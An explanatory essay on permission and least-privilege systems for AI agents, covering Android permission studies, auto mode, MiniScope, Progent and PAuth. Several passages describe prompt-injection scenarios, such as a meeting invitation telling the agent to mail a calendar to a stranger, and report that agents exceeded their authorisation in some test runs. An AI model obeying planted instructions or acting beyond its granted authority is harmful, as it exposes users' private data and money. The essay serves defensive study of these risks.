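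Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), at two American universities and Microsoft, provide the best independent measurement in *Ajar*. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office jobs, and asked five systems about thousands of actions that the tasks didn't need. In one task, the agent has to read a landlord's notice and raise the monthly rent payment to 1,200. Redirecting a different payment to a stranger's account uses the same tool but is plainly unnecessary, as is checking the balance.

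Each unneeded action has a weight for its potential harm, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. A system's score is the total weight of the unneeded actions it allows, divided by the total weight of all the unneeded actions it is asked about. Suppose it is asked about only two, checking the balance (1) and paying a stranger (27). It scores 1/28 (0.04) if it blocks only the payment, and 27/28 (0.96) if it blocks only the balance check.

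Auto mode scored 0.30. Four research systems, most of which try to work out what each task requires, scored between 0.08 and 0.11 with the same underlying model. A list of the tools each task needs, with no limit on how the agent uses them, scored 0.36. Auto mode was therefore only slightly tighter than the list. The comparison favors the list, though, because the researchers compiled it from the benchmark's own answers, and nobody has such answers for real work.

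The research systems' tighter limits often meant that agents completed fewer tasks. Auto mode reduced the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points, whereas three of the four research systems reduced it by between 11 and 35 points. The fourth did not reduce it, so a tighter limit can leave task completion unaffected. Auto mode also has a different purpose. Anthropic designed it to stop actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, not to prevent what Sharma and colleagues measured, such as an unneeded look at a bank balance.

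The test has other limits. It covers office tasks, while Anthropic built the check for programming. The researchers set 73% of the labels by their own judgement rather than the benchmark's. They could also score auto mode only on actions its agent proposed. Still, the intervals they report clearly separate auto mode from the four research systems, and the difference is in the direction one would expect if a check tests for harm instead of need.

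Anthropic replies that users had already given up narrow grants. By June 2026, a quarter of sessions began with the checks off, and many other users had allow rules that had nearly the same effect. Auto mode allows much that a perfect grant would block, but hardly anyone had a perfect grant. A check that catches most dangerous commands is a clear gain for users who are in bypass mode or approve whatever appears.

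This argues strongly for offering the check, but less strongly for giving up on narrow grants. Users abandoned those grants partly because Anthropic had built the product to show them dozens of raw commands, with a button to stop the prompts. The 84% fall in prompts under the sandbox suggests that a vendor can prompt users much less and still keep a firm boundary, if it makes the boundary easy to set up. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated users with assumed rates of fatigue, adds that cutting prompts helps only if the prompts that matter remain. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over what an agent may do or reach. One wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them.

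A company can use the check inside a sandbox, with a narrow token, and Anthropic still recommended isolated environments for auto mode in its launch post. Its August article also advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. This is sensible but relies on the user knowing when production is at stake, and the task at PocketOS was in staging.

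## How people understand permissions: from Android to AI assistants

When someone asks an assistant to plan a weekend away, the permission request will probably name a resource, such as her calendar or a folder of scanned documents, and she has to work out whether the trip requires it. Yan calls this difficulty "semantic, not numerical". People care about consequences such as spending or deletion, which the technical names of an agent's tools don't describe. Researchers found a similar mismatch on Android phones more than ten years ago.

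### Android's lists of permissions

Early versions of Android, Google's phone operating system, used *install-time* permissions. A developer declared which permissions an app needed. The user saw the list just before installing the app and could accept all of it or cancel. In principle this suits least privilege fairly well, because somebody can check which permissions an app's code uses.

*Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) introduced a tool that compares the permissions an app requests with those its code can use. In an automated run on 900 apps, the tool flagged 323 (35.8%) for requesting permissions they didn't need. Among the flagged apps whose code it could fully analyse, 56% had only one extra permission and 94% had four or fewer.

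Much of this came from developers' confusion about which permissions their apps needed. Android's documentation gave the required permissions for 78 of the commands an app could call, but Felt and colleagues found 1,259 that required one. Some developers requested the camera permission for apps that only opened the phone's own camera program, which already had that permission. Felt and colleagues also note that developers had an incentive to ask for too much, because an app that later needed more permissions would stop updating automatically. People who set fixed permissions for an agent that must run without interruption have the same incentive.

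Users were in a poor position to correct the developers. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in person. In both groups, about 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app. Among the people they observed, 42% didn't know that the installation screen listed permissions.

The survey also tested whether people understood the permissions. Of the 302 respondents who answered three multiple-choice questions, 8 got all three right. The scoring was strict, because a respondent had to choose every correct option and no incorrect one, and about half of the answers included at least one correct option. Still, some mistakes were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty people correctly said that it let an app place calls, and 27 said that it let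 the app charge purchases to their credit card. The heading mentioned a consequence, which is what they wanted to know, but it was too vague to show how the app could cost them money.

### Asking when the app wants the data

A list shown at installation also can't show why an app uses a permission at a particular moment. To study this for *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones to use for a week. The phones recorded 27 million uses of permissions, three-quarters of them when the user had no sign that the app was running.

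Afterwards, the researchers showed each participant screenshots taken when an app had requested something sensitive, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), although the apps already had permission for all of them. In 79 of the 149 cases, the participant thought the request had nothing to do with what the app was for. "It wasn't doing anything that needed my current location," one explained. Participants would have allowed the other 274 requests, mainly because they thought the requests were necessary for the app's core function (195 requests).

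By 2015, Apple's iOS and the newest version of Android had moved to *run-time* permissions for some resources. They asked the user the first time an app tried to use one, so she could connect the request with what she was doing. Asking every time was infeasible because the apps in the study used sensitive permissions about every 20 seconds, so the first answer had to apply to all later uses.

A participant's first answer to a permission request was a poor guide to her later ones. In a study by Wijesekera and colleagues, when a participant judged two requests from the same app for the same permission, her answers matched only 51.3% of the time. If people block 35% of requests, two unrelated answers would match about as often (0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 55%). A first answer was far more useful when the app was visible during both requests or hidden during both, in which case the answers matched 83.5%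 of the time.

The researchers explain this with *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people judge a flow of information by the norms of the setting where it happens. A later paper, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposes a model that prompts the user again only when it infers that the circumstances have changed.

### Why neither kind fits an agent

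*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) argues that agents need a new way of granting permissions. Install-time permissions require a list of the resources an agent will need, which nobody can write in advance. Run-time permissions suit phones because an app needs only a handful of resources while it runs. But an assistant that books a trip may need a name, a date of birth, a passport number, a payment card and a calendar, and may send them to different places.

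Asking for permission only the first time could still produce many more prompts for an agent than for a phone. In the 2015 phone study, asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility would have shown participants an average of 34 prompts in the first week, and the researchers expected far fewer after that. A phone's owner eventually runs out of new combinations. The scenarios that Wu and colleagues wrote for their study involve 21 tools and 75 general kinds of data, which makes 1,575 possible pairs. Most of these would never arise, but an agent could keep making requests for new pairs for a long time, and the same pair can serve different purposes at different times.

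MiniScope, a research system, adapts phone-style permissions to agents. Wu and colleagues still see a use for install-time permissions when a person connects an account through OAuth, but for the data an agent uses as it works, they propose a permission assistant that learns from a user's earlier decisions and answers for that user. This could work only if people's decisions follow a pattern, so the researchers first looked for one.

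### What people would let an assistant share

The researchers recruited 205 American adults online and excluded two for invalid responses. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant of the future and worked through *vignettes*, which are short invented scenarios. In each one, the assistant was carrying out a request, such as retrieving last year's tax details, and asked to share certain data with a tool. For each piece of data, the participant could choose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". Five of the 20 scenarios about permissions included data the task didn't need, and the researchers warned participants that this might happen.

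Participants' choices depended heavily on the subject of the task. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment scenarios but only 22.2% in finance. The tool also mattered. In travel scenarios, they chose "always share" for 50.8% of the data going to a weather service but 17.8% of the data involving a cloud drive, which held passport scans and visa records. A single permission for all travel tasks would therefore be too coarse. Younger people and those more familiar with AI were more willing to choose "always share", while men and women hardly differed.

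Participants also seemed to become more careful when the assistant made mistakes. The share who never chose "always share" was 17.2% when the assistant asked only for necessary data and 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because there were fewer faulty scenarios and so fewer chances to choose any given answer. But the share who never chose "never share" fell from 32% to 21.2%, even though fewer chances would tend to raise it.

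For some of the tasks, participants had also said which data they thought the assistant would need. Adding the two "yes" answers together shows how closely their permissions followed those judgements.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often the participant allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People allowed what they believed the task required, which is roughly how they should decide under least privilege. But they were often wrong about what it required, and the third row shows the consequence. The last row is more worrying because these participants had correctly judged the data unnecessary and still shared it more than a third of the time. Some may have assumed that the assistant knew better than they did.

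Wu and colleagues found that allowing data a task doesn't need, which they call over-permissioning, was much more common than refusing data it does need. Nine in ten participants over-permissioned at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and nobody got every permission right. Mistakes depended heavily on the kind of data. Participants wrongly allowed the name of an office workspace in 88.9% of cases, probably because it seemed harmless and they weren't sure what it was for. They withheld a necessary social security number in 46.3% of cases and a child's name in 65.1%.

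These refusals aren't necessarily errors. The researchers decided what each task needed, and users may disagree. A parent may understand that a booking form asks for her child's name and still prefer to type it in herself. Wu and colleagues suggest that a made-up name would sometimes be enough. A permission system that treats every such refusal as an error to correct would work against the user.

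### How far people agree with themselves and each other

Many participants either allowed or refused every request within a given topic. About 85% did so in the entertainment and smart-home scenarios, compared with 32% to 44% in shopping, finance and travel. The people whose answers varied most tended to distrust AI and care about privacy, and they based their decisions on how sensitive the data was. In finance, for example, they would share a savings goal but not a bank account number. Consistent answers are therefore partly a sign that someone isn't distinguishing much between requests.

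Wu and colleagues also report that 69.7% of pairs of participants who saw the same requests had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data. That sounds like broad agreement, but it needs a baseline. Participants allowed roughly four in five requests for necessary data. Two people who each did so at random would agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of the requests. The paper's measure, Jaccard similarity, is slightly different but would also come to about two-thirds by chance. Much of the agreement may just reflect the fact that most people say yes to most things.

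How much participants agreed depended on the kind of data. Nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, but participants split almost evenly on account credentials and employment details, which are among the data that could hurt them most. The standard deviation for these was 0.498, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a yes-or-no answer.

### A model that predicts the answer

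The permission assistant that Wu and colleagues built from these answers combines two methods. The first is collaborative filtering, a common technique in recommendation systems, which finds people whose past choices resemble the user's and predicts that she will choose as they did. In the second, a language model predicts her next decision from her earlier ones and a description of her, including her age range, education and attitude to privacy. The assistant combines the two by also giving the language model the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering. The model then outputs "allow" or "deny" with a confidence level.

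The researchers tested it on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, always on questions it had not seen.

| What the model used | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier decisions by the user | 100% | 66.9% |
| Her decisions on 1 to 4 earlier tasks | 100% | 77.7% |
| Her decisions on 4 to 16 earlier tasks | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, but answering only when highly confident | 25.9% | 94.4% |

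The first figure is weaker than it looks, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests, so a rule that allowed everything would have been right 69.3% of the time. The model is still preferable, since that rule would have shared everything people wanted to withhold, while the model without any history wrongly allowed 30.6% of those items. The improvement from a few earlier decisions is more encouraging, because a new user could supply them in a few minutes.

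An accuracy of 85.1% is modest for an agent that makes many decisions in one task. Over 20 decisions, the expected number of errors is 20 × 0.149, or about three. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting through the task without any would be

0.851²⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about 4%. They aren't independent, since the model was right every time for 12.7% of users and averaged only 69.7% for the fifth it served worst. Some people would therefore have many flawless tasks and others almost none.

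In about two of the three errors, the model would refuse to share something the user would have allowed, and in the other it would disclose something she didn't want shared. A wrong refusal interrupts the task, but she can correct it, whereas she can't take back a passport number once the model has shared it. The model leans towards caution with some sensitive data. It refused to share payment details in 87.5% of the cases where people would have shared them, which would make it frustrating to use for shopping.

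At 94.4% accuracy, the model would decide only about 5 of the 20 requests and leave 15 to the user, and there would still be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one error among the five. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests, but it can't handle new kinds of data.

These figures leave out a large group of answers because Wu and colleagues tested the model only on "always" and "never". For data that the task needed, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so in more than half of cases they wanted the assistant to ask again. Yan's participants also chose "ask" for most of their standing rules. If someone has said that she wants to decide next time, even an accurate prediction of her decision doesn't give her what she asked for.

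Predicting what a person would allow also differs from applying least privilege. The study shows that people allow a good deal that their tasks don't need, and even a perfect predictor would reproduce that excess. The model could be a sensible second check after something else has limited the request to what the task requires.

### Whether answers to vignettes predict conduct

The accuracy figures measure how well the model predicts answers in an online study. Participants did not risk their real social security numbers, which may have made them share more, but no booking failed when they withheld one, which may have made them share less. It is therefore hard to say whether people would share more or less with a real assistant. The researchers also asked about privacy at the start to make participants more careful, then warned them about unnecessary requests. People using an ordinary assistant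 get no such preparation. Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten real permission prompts, though mostly for programming work.

The Android research gives further reason for doubt. In their 2012 paper, Felt and colleagues watched people install apps, partly because people's actions don't always match the privacy preferences they profess. Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 participants two standard privacy questionnaires and found no significant relation between their scores and the requests they wanted to block, though a sample that small could have missed a weak relation. Their study is closer to actual behavior than the vignettes are, because it concerned real requests that apps made during a week of ordinary phone use, but its participants also only said what they would have blocked.

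Wu and colleagues' evidence of consistency comes from a single session of about 18 minutes, so it doesn't show that people would give the same answers a month later. Their study suggests that people might not, since participants gave different answers after the assistant asked for something it didn't need. A model trained on someone's decisions before such a mistake could keep sharing data after that person had lost confidence in the assistant.

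Another problem is that people who use agents at work see only part of what the agents do. Salerno and colleagues conclude from their interviews and survey that software practitioners understand agents mainly through what is visible to them. Their participants cared whether an action matched what they had wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The researchers recommend that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan. People without professional experience of software, such as someone using an agent to plan a holiday, probably need this help more than the practitioners do.

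### When agreement could justify a default

An agent vendor or service platform might use findings like these to choose its default settings. If nearly everyone is happy for an assistant to use their music history, asking each new user about it distracts them from more important decisions, such as whether to share their bank details. A shared default makes sense for music history because a wrong guess affects few people and does them little harm.

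The same reasoning doesn't hold for account credentials. Participants were split almost evenly, so any single setting would be wrong for nearly half of them, and the assistant should ask the user. This split doesn't show up in averages across all kinds of data.

Users can also agree because they share a misunderstanding. Most participants would have let the assistant share the workspace name, and a default based on their votes would make that unnecessary disclosure permanent for everyone. The vendor usually knows better than its users what a tool requires, and it should check by running the tool without the data before it consults their preferences. An earlier proposal for Android, which Wijesekera and colleagues took as their starting point, sorted permissions by the harm they could do. It would have granted most of them automatically and kept prompts for 12, including those for location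 and reading text messages. Potential harm seems a better basis for a default than a poll, although somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

Users also need to be able to change a default that doesn't suit them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did, but they tended to rely on AI guardrails as the only alternative to constant prompts, and users could not always control those guardrails.

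## Working out permissions from the task: MiniScope, Progent and PAuth

When someone chooses "Open" in a word processor and picks a file, the operating system can treat that choice as permission for the program to open that file and no other. She never sees a permission request, and nobody has to choose a default for her. Several research groups are trying to give agents access in a similar way, by working out from the task what the agent should be allowed to do.

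### Picking a file as permission to open it

On an ordinary desktop computer, a word processor can usually open every file its user can, and the file-open dialog only selects which one to load. With Hardy's capabilities, the word processor can start with no access to those files. The operating system shows the user a list of files, and when the user picks one, it gives the program a capability for that file alone.

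Polaris, a research system that Hewlett-Packard's laboratory built for Windows XP in the mid-2000s, did roughly this for existing programs. It ran each one in a restricted account and gave it access to a file when the user opened that file. Ka-Ping Yee, one of its designers, had argued for the principle in a 2004 article, *Aligning Security and Usability*. He called it security by designation, and contrasted it with security by admonition, in which software interrupts people with warnings.

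In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed *user-driven access control*, which relies on trusted on-screen controls. As *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it, when a user drags a file onto an upload control, the system treats the drag as permission for that upload only. This comes close to least privilege with almost no extra work for the user, who had to pick the file anyway.

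### Why a sentence is less exact than a click

Suppose the woman with the calendar types "summarise this week's meetings and email the summary to Ana". If she had clicked on five calendar entries and a contact card, her clicks would have identified exactly which meetings and which Ana she meant. A model that has only her sentence must decide whether "this week" includes Saturday, whether a dentist's appointment is a meeting, and which of her two contacts called Ana should get the email. She also can't click on the summary, because it doesn't exist yet.

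Three research systems try to turn such a sentence into limits on access: MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) and PAuth, which *Beyond OAuth* proposes.

| System | Where the limits come from | What checks each action | When the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and the service's published scopes | A checker between the agent and the service | When the plan needs a scope she hasn't granted |
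| Progent | Rules that a model writes from the task and revises as the agent works | A checker between the agent and its tools | When a revision would allow something new |
| PAuth | Rules that each service derives from the task | The service itself | When an action doesn't match the task |

### MiniScope: the smallest set of scopes

MiniScope starts from a service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that each *method* (a command that programs can send) accepts. If one scope allows everything that another does and more, MiniScope places the broader scope higher in a hierarchy. Google Calendar has 37 methods and 17 scopes, which form a hierarchy five levels deep.

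The agent then submits its plan as a list of calls, and a solver looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. Let *x*ₛ be 1 if the solver picks scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises

Σ cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ,

on the condition that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more methods than picking scopes for the whole plan. Suppose a plan contains calls A and B. Scope P allows A and two other methods, scope Q allows B and three others, and scope R allows A, B and three others. The narrowest scope for A is P and the narrowest for B is Q, but together they allow seven methods, while R covers both calls and allows only five. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where programs can reach 24 of the 37 methods by more than one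 route through the hierarchy.

If the plan needs new scopes, MiniScope shows them to the user with the service's own description. She can refuse them or allow them once, for the session or always. MiniScope keeps her credentials and gives the agent a session token that works only through MiniScope's checker, so the agent can't use her credentials to bypass the checker.

To test the solver, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave several models the same plans and documentation and asked them to choose the scopes. For requests that spanned several services, GPT-5 allowed 12% more methods than the solver on average, and Qwen 3, an open model, allowed 119% more. The models had the exact plans, so these figures don't include errors from misreading what the user wanted.

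The researchers also used the solver to check real products, the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. Six of the connectors they examined requested more access than their features needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, only let users read emails but requested permission to change and delete them. Google offered a narrower scope in this case, so the agent vendor was responsible for the excess.

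MiniScope adds little delay. Requests across several services took 5.23 seconds with MiniScope, compared with 4.91 without it, not counting the time the user spends answering. Such requests took 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

The user's effort is harder to judge because the researchers simulated it. In three months of simulated Gmail requests, MiniScope prompted the user to confirm 18% to 60% of them, depending on the user's habits. A user who always clicks "Always allow" sees only the first few prompts, and after that her agent has broad, fixed permissions again.

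The evaluation covers permissions, delay and confirmations, but not how many attacks MiniScope stops. In one worked example, an email contains an instruction for the agent to delete the message after replying. Deletion needs a wider scope, so the user sees an unexpected request for full access to her Gmail. This helps if she hasn't already granted that scope and she reads the request.

### The access left over in the request to Ana

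The request to Ana needs at least three calls, and Google has a fairly narrow scope for each.

| Call | Scope | What the task needs | What the scope allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the meetings | `calendar.events.readonly` | This week's work meetings | Reading every event on all her calendars |
| Find Ana's address | `contacts.readonly` | One address | Reading all her contacts |
| Send the summary | `gmail.send` | One message to Ana | Sending any number of messages to anyone |

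The agent needs all three scopes unless the user supplies Ana's address herself. Yet these scopes are enough for the lethal trifecta, because the agent can read private events, can send email, and will read meeting invitations, which strangers can write. A stranger could write an invitation instructing the agent to send the whole calendar to another address, and the agent would need no further scope to do it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the scopes already granted.

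MiniScope's solver can also choose a broader scope than necessary because it judges breadth by the number of methods a scope works with. For example, Google has a scope for reading events only on calendars the user owns, which exposes less data than the scope for reading events on every calendar she can see. But the first scope works with more methods, so MiniScope ranks it as broader. A developer can change the solver's weights, for example to penalize deletion more heavily, but the scopes still can't express limits such as "this week" or "to Ana".

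AgenTRIM instead restricts which tools an agent can see at each step, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). While reading the calendar, for example, the agent might have no tool for sending email. This shortens the time in which a planted instruction can do harm, but the agent eventually needs the email tool, which can also be used to email a stranger.

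### Progent: rules that narrow automatically

Progent also limits what the agent can do *with* each tool. For example, a rule can allow `send_email` only to one particular address. The checker blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else.

For the request to Ana, Progent might work like this:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model writes a policy from the request and the list of tools. It allows reading this week's events, searching the contacts for Ana and sending email. The model doesn't know Ana's address yet, so it can't limit the recipient.
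2. The contact search returns Ana's address. The model proposes a new policy that allows email only to that address. This narrows the agent's access, so it takes effect at once.
3. The agent reads an invitation that tells it to send the calendar to a stranger. If the text fools the model, it may propose adding the stranger's address. This would widen the agent's access, so Progent asks for approval.

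Progent doesn't rely on the model to say whether a change is narrower or wider. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy allows and A(P′) is the set that the proposed one allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A program called a *solver* checks this by proving whether one set of logical conditions includes another. The set of allowed calls can therefore only stay the same or shrink between approvals.

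This guarantee is real, but it covers only changes to the policy. If the first policy is too wide, nothing requires the model to narrow it. The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that reads the calendar before it looks up Ana's address reads the stranger's invitation while it can still email anyone. A first policy that left out email would be safer, but the user would then have to approve adding it.

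Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office jobs, which also contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%.

In these runs, Progent approved every widening automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval step therefore contributed little to the low figures. Much of the reduction came from the model's first policy, which cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5% without later changes. When a person reviewed the first policy and each widening, no attacks succeeded. But the researchers assumed this person would reject a malicious address, so the result doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

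Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, which is encouraging compared with the constant prompts in Claude Code. The paper doesn't report how much time Progent adds, but it must add some, because a model writes the first policy and checks whether to revise it as the agent works.

Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only actions the task needs. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks in which planted text persuades the agent to recommend a different hotel. In the request to Ana, an attacker could plant text in an invitation instructing the agent to include details of a private medical appointment in the summary, and the email would still go to the permitted address.

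The rules also apply to each call separately, regardless of earlier calls, as *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A rule that allows one email to Ana therefore allows 50, unless the model withdraws the rule after the first email.

### PAuth: each service checks the task

PAuth moves the check to the service platform. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that OAuth is fundamentally flawed because it can authorise "transfer" but not "transfer $100 to Bob". Adding a scope for each amount and recipient would create too many scopes to manage. It also wouldn't help with a task such as "pay a quarter of my Citi balance from my Chase account", because nobody knows the amount until Citi returns the balance.

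Under PAuth, the user signs the text of her task, and every service involved receives a copy. A language model at each service translates the task into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts a *slice*, the part of the code that determines the calls to that service. Chase's slice requires the transfer to go to her Citi account and equal a quarter of the Citi balance.

Chase also needs to know that the agent hasn't invented the balance, so Citi returns it in a signed *envelope* that records the amount and where it came from. If the envelope contains $1,200, Chase accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or to pay somebody else, Chase asks the user about that specific payment.

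The model that writes the rules reads only the user's task and the tool descriptions, so a planted email can't influence them. An attacker who controls the agent can't forge Citi's signature either. These protections are much stronger than instructing the agent to stay within its permissions.

PAuth's evaluation used 100 tasks, five of them new shopping tasks and the rest adapted from AgentDojo. It also included 634 calls that the tasks didn't require, such as payments to the wrong person. PAuth blocked all 634. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through without asking the user anything, and all 100 after the researchers reworded the other 29 to remove vague or indirect references.

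"Blocked" here means that PAuth asked the user to approve the action, since it never refuses one outright. A user who approves every request would let the 634 calls through. A request to approve one payment, showing the amount and recipient, is easier to answer than most of Claude Code's prompts, but the study had no human participants, so it didn't test how users would respond.

For the request to Ana, no service can predict the exact words of the summary that the model will write, and PAuth treats such text as a value that nothing can match. By the paper's description, the mail service would therefore ask the user to approve the email. Alternatively, the agent could write the summary first and put it into a revised task for the user to sign. Either way, the user would have to read the email before it goes out. This extra step is reasonable because it closes the gap that Progent leaves,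 though people often delegate such emails precisely to avoid reading them.

PAuth also requires more of service platforms than the other two systems do. Each service has to run a language model, which cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests. The paper gives no figure for delay. Each service also sees the whole task, so a mail provider would learn what the user had asked her bank to do. A company that can't wait for its suppliers to support PAuth could run an intermediary that holds the tokens and checks the calls, but everyone would then have to trust that intermediary.

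### Vague requests and needs that appear later

Vague wording in a request matters more as the limits get tighter. MiniScope works without a definition of "this week" because the calendar scope covers every week. With Progent, the model has to choose dates. If it chooses Monday to Friday and the user has a training session on Saturday, the checker will block a call that she wanted. The agent may then send Ana a summary that leaves out Saturday, without anyone noticing that a call was blocked.

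PAuth handles vague requests by asking for clarification or by having the agent rewrite the task. One AgentDojo request is to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack. The researchers' version names the channels and gives her email address. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem from authorisation, and they are right that OAuth would grant too much even for a clear request. But when a system derives permissions from the user's words, any ambiguity in those words makes the permissions unclear too, so in practice the two problems occur together.

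The rewriting also requires some trust in the agent, which PAuth otherwise assumes may be hostile. The agent finds the missing details, and the user has to check them. PAuth lists careful review of every task among the things it depends on. Reviewing one complete task may work better than answering a stream of prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions.

Other needs become clear only after the work has begun. Suppose the agent reads in a calendar entry that the agenda is in a shared document. To write a useful summary, it now needs access to that document, which was in neither the user's request nor the first plan.

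MiniScope would run its solver again, keep the scopes it already has and add those that cover the new call while allowing the fewest extra methods. The resulting set can allow more methods than necessary. In the earlier example, an agent that already has P for call A and later needs B will add Q, for a total of seven methods, although R alone would have allowed five.

Progent would treat access to the document as widening the agent's permissions and ask for approval. Shi and colleagues point out that a real need for wider access can arrive in the same way as a planted instruction. In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice, and the list requires reading the user's other emails and posting on Slack. The agent can't finish the job without that access, but an attacker's email could request the same thing. The user can tell the two apart if she knows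 Alice and expected such a list, but the solver can only report that the access would grow.

### When the model that writes the rules is wrong

A model may not write an exact limit even when the policy language can express one. *Ajar*, a study of unneeded access by Sharma and colleagues, shows this with the task of raising a rent payment to 1,200. Progent's policies allowed the correct amount, but also 0, 0.01 and 12,000. AC4A, another system in which a model writes the policy, allowed all four amounts with one model, which would leave the payment unprotected. With another model it refused all four, so the rent increase would go unpaid.

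This is one task out of 97, but it shows why a low attack success rate isn't enough. An attack test reveals the gap only if one of its planted instructions asks for a wrong amount. *Ajar* also found that a system's score changed with the underlying model and when the researchers repeated the same questions. The same four researchers wrote *Ajar* and *Beyond OAuth*, and *Ajar* doesn't test PAuth, so there is no independent comparison of the two approaches.

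*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two further objections to Progent. People make mistakes when they write its policies by hand, and a planted instruction may lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second problem if whoever approves changes is paying attention. Attacks on the policy updates raised the attack success rate only slightly even when Progent approved every change, so the model resisted many of them by itself.

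Sharma, Jiang and colleagues argue that errors in PAuth will nearly always be harmless. If the model writes the wrong code, the rules will probably fail to match the agent's call, and the user will see an extra question. An error would let an attack through only if the wrong rule happened to match the attacker's account number and amount.

This is convincing for random errors but less so for misreadings, because the agent and the service may both use language models that misread the same sentence in the same way. If both pick the wrong Ana, the call will match the rule and the email will go to her. In the tests, four models produced correct code for every task they tried, but the researchers say that most of those tasks were clear and complete.

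### Measuring excess access and wrongful refusals

Attack success and task completion both depend on what the agent happens to do in a test. If the agent ignores a planted instruction, the test doesn't show whether the permission system would have allowed the harmful call. *Ajar* therefore submits calls directly to the permission system, in 10,471 tests that each check one call at one point in a task.

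*Ajar* measures both leakage, the weighted share of unneeded calls that a system allows, and *sufficiency*, the share of necessary calls that it allows. A system needs low leakage and high sufficiency, because refusing every call makes both scores 0 and allowing every call makes both 1.

A third measure, over-restriction, covers calls that the agent is entitled to make but could do without at that moment. In the rent task, the agent can reasonably start by reading the landlord's notice or by listing the scheduled payments. A system is over-restrictive if it blocks the agent from reading the notice because the agent has already listed the payments.

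These measures are only as reliable as the benchmark tasks they use. AgentDojo's checks count 5 of its 16 banking tasks as complete even if the agent does nothing, so Sharma and colleagues excluded them when measuring sufficiency. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) found a coding error in another AgentDojo check that makes one of its conditions true for any payment. The same paper ran six attacks on an undefended agent, and four succeeded. The other two failed because the agent never opened the data containing the planted text, not because it resisted them.

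Different test methods can also produce different results. AgentDojo includes a simple defence in which a model picks the necessary tools before the agent starts. Shi and colleagues found that this defence reduced task completion more than Progent did. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), using published runs with a different version of GPT-4o, describes task completion under the same defence as unchanged, at 69.7%. That paper tested its own list of allowed tools by replaying recorded runs and found 60.1% task completion. It warns that a replay counts a task as failed once the list blocks a call, although a live agent might have found another way to complete it.

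Benchmarks built around attacks also miss cases where an agent oversteps its authority without being attacked, as in the deletion at PocketOS. In Authorization-Bench, an earlier test that *DelegationBench* (2026) cites, agents exceeded their authorisation in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs, and did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

The largest gap in the evidence is how often these systems would wrongly refuse actions in real work. A language model wrote MiniScope's test requests, with instructions to cover as many of each service's methods as possible, but people don't choose their requests that way. Progent's and PAuth's tasks mostly come from AgentDojo, where each task has a known solution and all the necessary tools are available. Even if PAuth's reworded tasks were typical of what people ask, its 100 successes out of 100 would be compatible with a true failure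 rate of up to about 3%.

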